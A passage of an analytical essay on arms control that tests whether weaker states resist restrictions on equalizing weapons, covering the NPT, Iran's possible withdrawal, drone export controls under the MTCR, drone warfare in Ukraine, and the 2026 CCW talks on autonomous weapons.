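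The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to avoid this problem in a 2016 study, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes. Six of 13 earlier statistical studies had found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that had similar estimates and were alike in other ways.

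In the matched sample of otherwise similar countries, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members of the treaty and 1.14 percent for members. However, matching can only account for characteristics that researchers can observe, and governments that want a bomb usually hide that aim. CSIS notes that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but doubts that statistics alone can ever settle the question.

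The record of states under inspection gives the finding some support. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The nuclear-armed states other than the five the treaty recognizes either never joined it or left.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

India fits the hypothesis well. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. The NPT would have let China keep its weapons while forbidding India to build any. India objected to this inequality, stayed out, and in 1974 exploded a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Like many states that refused the mine ban, though, India was refusing to forgo a weapon that its rival would keep.

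India lost much of its foreign nuclear trade for decades because it stayed out of the treaty. In 2008 the main supplier states, at American urging, made an exception that let India buy civil nuclear technology without joining. The exception helped the United States, which wanted a partner against China, but it also gave India one of the treaty's main rewards without requiring it to give up the bomb, as other states had done.

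Pakistan began its weapons program in 1972, soon after it lost a war to India and its eastern half became Bangladesh. It has long linked its position on the treaty to India's. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and eased its pressure over the program. Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, said the United States still objected to the program but "we will now set that aside for the time being" (Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald).

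Israel started its program in the 1950s, when it feared the combined armies of its Arab neighbors. It has never officially confirmed that it has the bomb. The forum's reviewers discuss research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, who found that American officials first tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from getting nuclear weapons, then pressed them not to test the weapons or reveal that they had them. Israel has since become the strongest military power in its region, so the weapon it acquired to offset its neighbors' armies now adds to its lead.

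### North Korea and Iraq

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but got into a dispute with inspectors over how much plutonium it had made. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors that would be less useful for making bombs. Each side later complained that the other had not kept its word. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No other state has left the treaty.

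The 1994 deal ran into both problems from the bargaining example. The United States was providing benefits over many years in return for restraint that North Korea could end at any time, and North Korea was giving up progress now for reactors that a later American government might not deliver.

Iraq was hiding a weapons program in 1991, but by the late 1990s it was obstructing inspectors even though it had no weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use the inspections to help organize Saddam Hussein's overthrow from within. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and when American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, many of their targets belonged to the services that protected the regime. The resulting uncertainty about Iraq's weapons contributed to the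 2003 invasion.

### Which states get the bomb?

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that these outcomes differ because a state needs both a reason and an opportunity to build nuclear weapons. It has a reason if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably protects it from. It has an opportunity if its enemies think they would lose too much by attacking the program before it succeeds.

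A stronger state has reason to bomb a weaker rival's nuclear program if it would lose less from the attack than from the rival getting the bomb. A weaker state that foresees this may not start a program. But if it can shell the stronger state's capital or has a powerful protector, an attack might do the stronger state more harm than the bomb would, and the program can go ahead. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China. Iraq had neither advantage when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

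Debs and Monteiro tested this against the history of nuclear programs since 1945, comparing states that built the bomb with others that considered or tried it. In their account, all ten states that built one were either strong relative to their enemies or had a powerful ally. Ten cases are not many, and it is partly a matter of judgment whether an ally protects a state well enough to deter an attack but too poorly to remove its reason to build. Still, the pattern matters for the hypothesis because the states with the most to gain from the bomb are often the least able to get it, so their membership in the NPT may reflect fear of attack more than satisfaction with its terms.

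Allies can stop a state's nuclear program in two ways, according to Debs and Monteiro. They can offer more protection, which removes the state's reason to build a bomb, or threaten to withdraw the protection they already give, which removes its opportunity. The threat works best on a state that depends heavily on its ally, as South Korea did.

Bas and Coe explain timing with a model in which one state can invest in a nuclear program while a rival imperfectly observes its progress. Without a deal, the rival waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Because it may misjudge the program's progress, it can attack too late or start a war over a program that was not close to success.

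### Were the states that disarmed foolish?

Libya and Ukraine are the usual examples of why a weak state should never give up its nuclear weapons, but two less famous cases should be considered alongside them.

| State | What it gave up | What it received | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, around 1990 | A way out of isolation, along with the end of apartheid | No attack |
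| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 long-range Soviet warheads | Western aid and promises to respect its borders | No attack |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads | Reactor fuel, Western aid and promises to respect its borders | Russian invasions in 2014 and 2022 |
| Libya | An unfinished program, in 2003 | An end to sanctions and isolation | NATO bombing and the fall of the regime in 2011 |

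Ukraine inherited its warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. None promised to fight on Ukraine's side. American officials chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight.

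Ukraine never had a working nuclear arsenal, which weakens the common claim that Russia would not have invaded if Ukraine had kept the weapons. Moscow controlled the launch codes, the long-range missiles were designed to reach the United States, and Ukraine lacked parts of the industry it needed to maintain the warheads. Its engineers could perhaps have overcome these problems in time, and a working arsenal might well have deterred Russia. But by trying, Ukraine would have lost Western aid while its economy was collapsing, and it might have provoked a Russian attack before the weapons were ready.

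Ukraine's case does support a narrower lesson about promises. Ukraine had shipped its last warheads to Russia by 1996 and could not get them back when Russia broke its word in 2014, which is a clear example of the commitment problem. The American and British assurances did not solve it, because they did not oblige either country to make a serious sacrifice for Ukraine.

Libya is a weaker example. Muammar Gaddafi's government had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design but had assembled little of the equipment, so it might not have had a weapon by 2011 even if it had continued the program. The uprising also began inside the country, where nuclear weapons would have been of little use. In return for disarming, Gaddafi got more than seven years of trade and diplomatic relations. But a nuclear weapon might have discouraged NATO from helping the rebels, and some governments that had welcomed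 Libya's disarmament took part in NATO's bombing. While the bombing was still going on, North Korea publicly cited Libya as a reason not to disarm.

South Africa and Kazakhstan don't prove that disarmament is safe either. South Africa gave up its bombs as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so its main outside threat was disappearing. States that don't expect an attack are more willing to disarm, and they are also less likely to be attacked.

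### Egypt and chemical weapons

Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, although Israel had not joined and already had nuclear weapons. But Egypt has refused to join the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the possession of chemical weapons and has 193 members. Egypt has said it won't join while Israel remains outside the NPT. Israel has signed the chemical convention but never ratified it.

Egypt's position resembles William Marcy's on privateers in 1856. Egypt offers to give up the option of cheaper weapons if Israel gives up more powerful ones. Some people have called chemical weapons the poor man's atomic bomb. If they are right, Egypt's refusal would be a simple case of a weaker state protecting an equalizer.

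But chemical weapons are a poor substitute for nuclear ones. Israel has protective equipment and could retaliate far more destructively, and Egypt has been at peace with Israel since 1979. Egypt's refusal to join the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably worth more as a bargaining tool than as a source of military strength, but Israel has so far shown no sign of joining the NPT in return. Egypt had little else to trade because it had already given up the nuclear option. Syria once justified its chemical weapons in similar terms but joined the convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening to attack it for using them.

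### The treaty in late 2026

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In 2015 it agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. That month the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

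The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published a statement on another American attack on February 28, 2026, and in October Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the United States as still waging war on Iran.

Inspectors have not been able to return to the Iranian sites bombed in 2025 or verify what happened to the enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), based on a confidential IAEA report from November, reports that the Bushehr power station is the only facility they have inspected since the attacks. Iran told the agency that it would not discuss resuming other inspections while President Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential.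 The transparency–security trade-off is severe here because an inspector who confirmed where the uranium was could also help an attacker find it, while secrecy would help Iran if it were building a bomb.

Iran was still in the treaty in late November, but pressure to leave was growing. In September, Iranian state media reported a withdrawal bill (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). By November, some calls to reconsider membership came from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader (Press TV, *Iran's NPT exit debate*, 2026). The lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi said that withdrawal bills were registered in parliament and that its members had the will to pass them (Tserkovny, *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, 2026).

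Leaving the treaty could be more dangerous for Iran than staying, even though the treaty has become less attractive to it. Supporters of withdrawal can point out that North Korea left, built the bomb and escaped invasion, while Iran stayed and its enemies bombed it, but North Korea had protection while it was building. If Iran gave three months' notice of withdrawal, its rivals would probably read it as a sign that a bomb was coming, which is when Bas and Coe expect an attack.

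The dispute also caused the failure of the treaty's 2026 review conference, where members meet to assess how well the treaty is working. On May 22, after four weeks in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided that there was no consensus and did not put the final draft forward. One paragraph of the draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on naming Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused to accept this, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

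The 11th review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Viet called the third failure "disastrous". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the more modest conclusion that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them. But it is hard to keep such disputes out when one member's main complaint is that a recognized nuclear state bombed it. The failure has no legal effect on the treaty, and members still expressed general support for it.

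Lithuania is loosening a restriction of its own for a different reason. Article 137 of its constitution forbids weapons of mass destruction and foreign military bases on its territory. Juozas Olekas, the speaker of parliament, said Lithuania adopted the article partly to help remove the occupying army, but that deterrence now mattered more, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian committee backs removing nuclear weapons ban from Constitution* (2026). On October 6, 2026, parliament backed an amendment to lift the weapons ban by 106 votes to 18, with six abstentions. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian parliament backs lifting constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction* (2026) reports that the final vote is planned for January 12, 2027 and needs at least 94 of the 141 members in favor. Reports differ on whether the amendment would also lift the ban on foreign bases. Xinhua's *Lithuania's parliament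 backs lifting constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction* (2026) says that ban would stay, but CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026) reported in July that the parties had agreed to lift both.

The change would let allies station nuclear weapons in Lithuania, though the NPT would still forbid the country a bomb of its own. NATO members have long held that the treaty allows this as long as the ally keeps control of the weapons, but other states dispute it. In March French President Emmanuel Macron proposed that partner countries could temporarily host French aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian lawmakers advance bid to remove constitutional weapons ban* (2026) reports that one Lithuanian party leader, Remigijus Žemaitaitis, called the amendment unnecessary because nuclear states could deploy weapons to defend the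 country anyway, and warned that Russia and Belarus would use it for propaganda. Hosting the weapons might make an ally's promise to defend Lithuania more believable to Russia, but the ally would still decide whether to use them.

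## Why did attempts to limit the spread of armed drones fail?

No treaty bans armed drones or limits how many a state may own. Governments have tried to control exports instead, mainly through rules that seven of them wrote in the 1980s to slow the spread of nuclear missiles. Those rules restrict the largest drones tightly, smaller ones loosely and the cheapest hardly at all.

### A suppliers' agreement

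The United States and six other industrial powers founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 partner governments. It is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), and each partner applies the shared guidelines through its own export laws.

The guidelines put the most sensitive items in Category I, which includes any complete missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Partners accept a "strong presumption to deny" sales of these, and they may not export factories for making them at all. Drones that can fly 300 kilometers with a smaller load are in Category II, where each government decides case by case. Approximate figures for four drones show what the thresholds catch:

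| Drone | Payload and range | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | 1,700 kg, over 1,800 km | Category I |
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | 150 kg, well over 300 km | Category II |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | 50 kg, over 1,000 km | Category II |
| Small drone that a pilot steers by video | 1–3 kg, 10–20 km | Generally not covered |

CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* traces the MTCR's payload and range thresholds to a Pentagon working group in 1983. A nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The 300-kilometer range came from the Korean Peninsula, the smallest region where the group expected nuclear missiles to spread. The thresholds therefore measure whether a drone could deliver a crude nuclear bomb, which has little to do with the drone's usefulness in a conventional war.

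The MTCR is an agreement among suppliers. Partners may build and use as many missiles and drones as they like, but if one partner refuses a sale, the others agree not to make it either. This works only if nobody outside the group can supply the same thing, which was broadly true of long-range missiles. CSIS credits the regime with helping to slow or reverse missile programs in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil, although in Iraq the main causes were a lost war and UN inspectors.

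In October 2016 the United States sponsored a declaration on armed drones, which 48 countries had signed by the end of the month (Jensen 2016, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*). They affirmed that international law applies to armed drones and called for responsible exports and for governments to report sales "where appropriate". The declaration set no limits on sales. Even so, France, Israel, Brazil, Russia and China did not sign, according to VOA's *US, 40 Other Countries Set Rules for Armed Drones*. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, predicted that the declaration would do little to slow the spread of drones and might hinder American exports.

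The signatories planned to start work on detailed standards in 2017. In 2023, *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), was still comparing forums where governments might negotiate rules for armed drones.

### More sellers and civilian parts

China has never joined the MTCR, though it agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service, press and expert reports name both China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones. Israel, which has sold drones for decades, also follows the guidelines without being a member. Iran has not promised to follow them.

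Turkey has been a partner in the Missile Technology Control Regime since 1997, but it could still export the TB2 widely without breaking any rule because the drone's payload is less than a third of the Category I threshold. Russia and Ukraine are partners too. Even a regime that included every supplier would have left most of today's drone trade to the judgment of each exporting government.

CSIS argues that American refusals to sell drones made the problem worse by encouraging Turkey, Israel and South Korea to build up their own industries and by opening the market to China. This is plausible for Turkey, which turned to its own designs after failing to buy armed American drones, but less so for Israel, whose drones the US Navy was already buying in the 1980s. CSIS also blames the MTCR for Ukraine having Turkish drones but no large American ones when Russia invaded in 2022. But Kuramitsu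 (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that Washington withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

Local production weakened the controls further. Russia first bought Shaheds from Iran and then began assembling them in Tatarstan. Ukrainian workshops build small attack drones from motors, cameras and circuit boards that hobbyists also use. No government can stop the sale of these parts without also stopping a large civilian trade, most of which starts in China. Bloomberg has reported that Russia gets nearly 90 percent of its Western-sanctioned critical technology from China, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026).

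### The United States loosens its rules

Starting in 2017, American officials asked the other MTCR partners to relax the treatment of slower drones. The regime changes its guidelines only by consensus, which the partners did not reach. In July 2020 the United States therefore announced its own interpretation, under which it would treat some Category I drones slower than 800 kilometers per hour, including the Reaper, as Category II. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, an American official justified the change partly by citing the spread of drone technology from China.

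In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews those for fighter aircraft. According to Kuramitsu, an official told Reuters that this would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The change also cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request to buy more than 100 Reapers.

The latest official statement, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), points toward more loosening. Published in August, it says that additional reforms to how the United States applies the MTCR "may be appropriate" so that close allies can contribute more. That month the Commerce Department also eased exports of commercial drones. Drones that can fly for less than three hours now need no license for most destinations, up from a cutoff of 30 minutes. Missile controls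 still apply to drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). On the day Commerce eased its rules, President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones. Together, the two measures suggest that the US government now cares more about building its own drone industry than about who else gets drones.

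### China tightens its controls on parts

China tightened some of its drone export controls in 2026 and loosened others. In August it ordered case-by-case reviews of controlled drone items bound for the United States, according to *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* (张, 2026). Since November 18 its exporters have also needed licenses to send certain drone engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors to any country. The same package simplifies exports of some products now common in civilian use, according to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026).

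Some of the licensed engines power the Shaheds that Russia assembles. The Moscow Times reports that Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, thanked China and asked it to enforce the rules strictly, though he said some critical components were still exempt. Ukraine, the weaker side in the war, welcomed this restriction on drone technology even though its own manufacturers also buy Chinese parts. That fits the narrower hypothesis, since Ukraine presumably expects to lose less than Russia from a control on engines for long-range attack drones. The case also suggests that one government that dominates the supply of parts may have more influence over the drone trade than 35 partners that control finished aircraft. (American controls on AI chips rely on a similar position.) It is doubtful that China will use that influence against Russia, an important partner.

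### Do drones help the weaker side?

Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020 convinced many people that drones had changed war. In six weeks, Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones, and Israeli Harop drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target, to destroy large numbers of Armenian tanks, guns and air defense vehicles. But Azerbaijan already had more than three times Armenia's population and military budget, so drones helped the stronger side win and widened the gap between the two.

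*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, examines the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war along with fighting in Libya and Syria. It argues that air warfare is a long competition between finding targets and hiding from attack, and that drones are part of that competition and have not ended it. Armenia's air defenses were mostly old and its troops were often badly concealed. A better-prepared army would have jammed or shot down more of the drones. On this view, drones don't close the gap between weak and strong armies, because strong armies are more likely to have the skills and supporting forces that make drones effective.

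Two of the co-authors, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, had made a related argument for expecting advanced drones to spread slowly in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). Such drones depend on bases, communication links, maintenance crews and analysts to interpret what their cameras record, and even rich countries with aircraft industries had struggled to build these systems.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much each unit costs and how much an armed force has to reorganize to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganization, so few navies operate them. If an innovation is cheap but requires a force to work differently, a flexible newcomer may adopt it faster than a large, established force. The theory therefore allows for technologies that help weaker states catch up with stronger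 ones, but only if the weaker states can reorganize.

### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine supports the skeptics on large drones. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion but became much less useful at the front once Russia had organized its air defenses. American Reapers have had similar trouble in Yemen, where the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, shot down at least seven in about six weeks in the spring of 2025. Each cost roughly $30 million. The drones that the MTCR controls most strictly are therefore vulnerable even to fairly modest air defenses.

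A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small drone that costs around $500 and carries a camera and a small explosive charge. The pilot steers it into the target while watching the video through goggles. Ukrainian officials put the country's drone production at about 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, and planned for more than 7 million in 2026. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small battlefield drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

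They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Even if seven in ten fail, each hit costs less than $2,000, while a tank costs millions. But the share of losses caused by drones overstates how much they added to Ukraine's strength. Ukraine relied on drones partly because it was short of artillery shells, which would have caused some of the same losses. Drones also do more damage when mines and artillery have already slowed the attackers.

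This record counts against the prediction that drones would spread slowly because they are hard to make. Volunteers and small firms assembled FPV drones from civilian parts, and pilots launch them without a runway. Gilli and Gilli's argument about support systems has held up better, since Ukrainian units depend on Starlink satellite internet, shared targeting software, repair workshops and trained pilots. Horowitz's theory probably fits best, since Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024 and later let units order equipment with points earned for confirmed hits. A weak state that bought the same drones without such changes would get much less out of them.

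The clearest equalizing effect has been at sea. Ukraine had almost no navy after the first weeks of the invasion, yet its explosive sea drones and missiles drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea. The Houthis, who also lack a real navy, attacked more than 100 merchant ships from late 2023, and many shipping companies began sending their vessels around Africa. The contribution of aerial drones to the Houthi campaign is hard to isolate because the group also used missiles and explosive boats. In both places the weaker side only had to make the sea too dangerous for others, which takes far less force than controlling it.

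Iran's own use of drones has been less successful against Israel. It launched about 170 at Israel in April 2024, and Israel and its partners shot them all down before they reached Israeli territory. A slow drone that has to fly more than 1,000 kilometers gives the defender hours of warning. Iran's exports haven't consistently helped weaker states either. The two largest exporters of military drones, the United States and Iran, account for 86 percent of recent exports, according to *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026), which uses data from the Swedish peace institute SIPRI. Iran was supplying Russia in its war against Ukraine, which received most of the U.S. shipments.

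### The cost of stopping a drone

Estimates of what a Shahed drone costs Russia vary widely, but $50,000 is a reasonable middle figure. An interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, so a defender that fired one at each drone would spend about 80 times as much as the attacker.

Ukraine mostly avoids this by using guns, jamming and, increasingly, small interceptor drones that cost around $2,500. If half of these miss, Ukraine needs two for each Shahed and pays $5,000, a tenth of what Russia paid. The same attack drone can therefore favor the attacker or the defender, depending on what the defender has available. (Neither figure includes radars or crews.)

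Firing an expensive missile at a cheap drone can also make sense. If the drone has a 50 percent chance of destroying electrical equipment worth $10 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so a $4 million missile is justified as long as the defender has enough of them. The main problem is often a shortage of missiles. The manufacturer delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot missiles in 2025, while Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine by Ukrainian counts, including decoys that carry no explosives. Russia was the stronger side in the war, but it was using a weapon that a much weaker country had designed.

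### Strong states copy cheap weapons

A weapon that helps the weaker side catch up can lose that effect once the stronger side adopts it too. If drones multiply both sides' power equally, the stronger side has the same relative advantage as before.

Russia has quickly copied Ukraine's use of drones. President Vladimir Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, not far below Ukraine's production. Russia was also the first to make wide use of drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. Jamming has also pushed both sides toward drones that can complete an attack without a pilot, which raises the separate question of whether to ban weapons that choose their own targets.

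Ukraine may still keep part of its gain from drones. Both sides use them to watch a strip many kilometers deep along the front, where vehicles can hardly move without being attacked. Like minefields, the drones slow Russian advances and increase Russian losses, but they also make it harder for Ukraine to retake land.

The United States has copied the Shahed as well. In December 2025 it announced that it had sent a squadron of the copies, which cost about $35,000 each, to the Middle East. It is now seeking about 60,000 one-way attack drones for $450 million, or $7,500 each, according to Public Spend Forum's *Drone Autonomy Market Insights* (2026). But by late August, suppliers had delivered only 60 percent of the 22,320 FPV drones in the program's first round. Even with a large budget, producing a cheap weapon in large numbers takes time, so a weaker state that starts early may have an advantage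 for a few years.

### Nothing for states that abstained

A state that decided not to acquire armed drones got almost nothing in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members civil technology and some assurance that their neighbors would not build bombs. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) did not limit the drones or combat aircraft of a state's rivals, and it offered no money or security guarantee in exchange for going without drones. Once drones had proved useful in war, a threatened government had good reason to look for another seller.

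This evidence does little to show whether weaker states resist restrictions more than stronger ones do. Nobody offered weaker states a ban that also bound their rivals, so they never had the chance to refuse one. They could only accept the suppliers' decisions or get around them, and fairly strong states such as Saudi Arabia and Turkey also looked for alternatives. The United States, the strongest state, did more than any other partner to loosen the rules.

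A better offer would have been easiest to make in the 2000s, when the United States, Israel and Britain were almost the only users of armed drones. But a mutual limit would have meant giving up a military advantage, and they had little fear of anyone else's drones. By 2016, when the United States was seeking common standards, China was already selling armed drones in the Middle East and Africa. Ukraine could be the next major supplier. *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that it has been wary of letting its manufacturers sell abroad while its own million soldiers need weapons. If Ukraine opens up exports, buyers will be able to choose designs it has tested against Russia.

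## When do weaker states ask for a ban?

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 governments that support binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. More than 70 states have joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Most of these supporters are militarily weak, while the United States and Russia oppose both efforts. This contradicts the broad version of the hypothesis, which predicts that weaker states will resist such restrictions.

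### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 members can block a decision. The CCW's group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting a description of the weapons the CCW might regulate. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening. The version the group adopted in September 2026 leaves out attacks where a person has chosen the specific target and timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

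This exclusion matters a good deal for states at war. A drone that flies to an area and attacks any tank it recognizes would be covered. If a pilot picks out a tank and software steers the drone for the last few hundred meters, the drone probably would not be covered. The experts also failed to agree on what to prohibit. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behavior users can't predict, and to restrict the rest.

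The CCW's review conference opened on November 16, 2026 and had to decide whether the experts should start negotiating a treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gives a midweek count. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Members had several proposals to choose from. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes one of them, a draft by Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer.

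| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

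The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document more easily as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise.

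The supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft still included a mandate for the experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 both were gone. The conference adopted a mandate for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

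The experts will meet on March 1–5 and August 30–September 3, 2027. Their chair will report progress to the CCW's annual meeting that November, and the group will submit its report to the 2028 meeting. In that report, the experts must recommend whether members should adopt the text as a binding protocol. They also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too.

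These governments had no veto in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes by majority. On October 29 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Although voting for talks commits a government to very little, the vote is a better guide to opinion than the Geneva outcome, partly because more than 60 UN members don't belong to the CCW.

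### Who wants binding rules?

Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013, when American drones were striking its territory. Its main rival, India, spends roughly eight times as much on its armed forces. Pakistan has told the UN that technology in general is "a force multiplier for a range of old and new weapons". In a 2021 speech, it complained that others had stalled its proposals for a balance of conventional forces in South Asia. It said that mixing advanced conventional weapons with strategic ones was "eroding strategic stability" there, and called for a stronger process on autonomous weapons. Pakistan has since submitted its own draft of a legal instrument.

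Pakistan supports a ban on autonomous weapons even though it stayed out of the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties. Nuclear weapons and mines help it hold off India's larger army, but it apparently expects autonomous weapons to help India more than they help Pakistan.

India's position reflects its place between China and Pakistan. In 2013 it told the CCW that controls on autonomous weapons should not widen the technology gap between states. It has since called a binding treaty premature.

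Other developing states mostly want binding rules. The African members of the CCW said in September 2026 that the experts' text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing states, submitted a paper calling for a binding instrument. Few of these states could build the most advanced autonomous weapons, and few face an enemy that has them, so it is hard to tell from their votes whether they fear the technology or have no use for it. Their speeches don't help much either. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) found that governments weigh factors they rarely mention in the talks, which makes the debate look like a simple choice for or against a treaty.

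Exposed states have been more hesitant to support a ban. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, said in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine, Poland and Estonia abstained in 2024 when the General Assembly voted to hold extra consultations on autonomous weapons. All three face Russia, which has more soldiers and would probably not join a treaty. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so they could restrict their own weapons without restricting Russia's, as happened with mines.

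But in November 2026 Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny. If autonomous drones help Ukraine against Russia, a weaker state seems to have offered to restrict an equalizer, which would count against even the narrow hypothesis. The evidence isn't very strong, because Ukraine could probably keep drones whose pilots choose the target, it could expect Russia to block the protocol anyway, and agreeing to negotiate kept it on the side of European governments whose help it needs.

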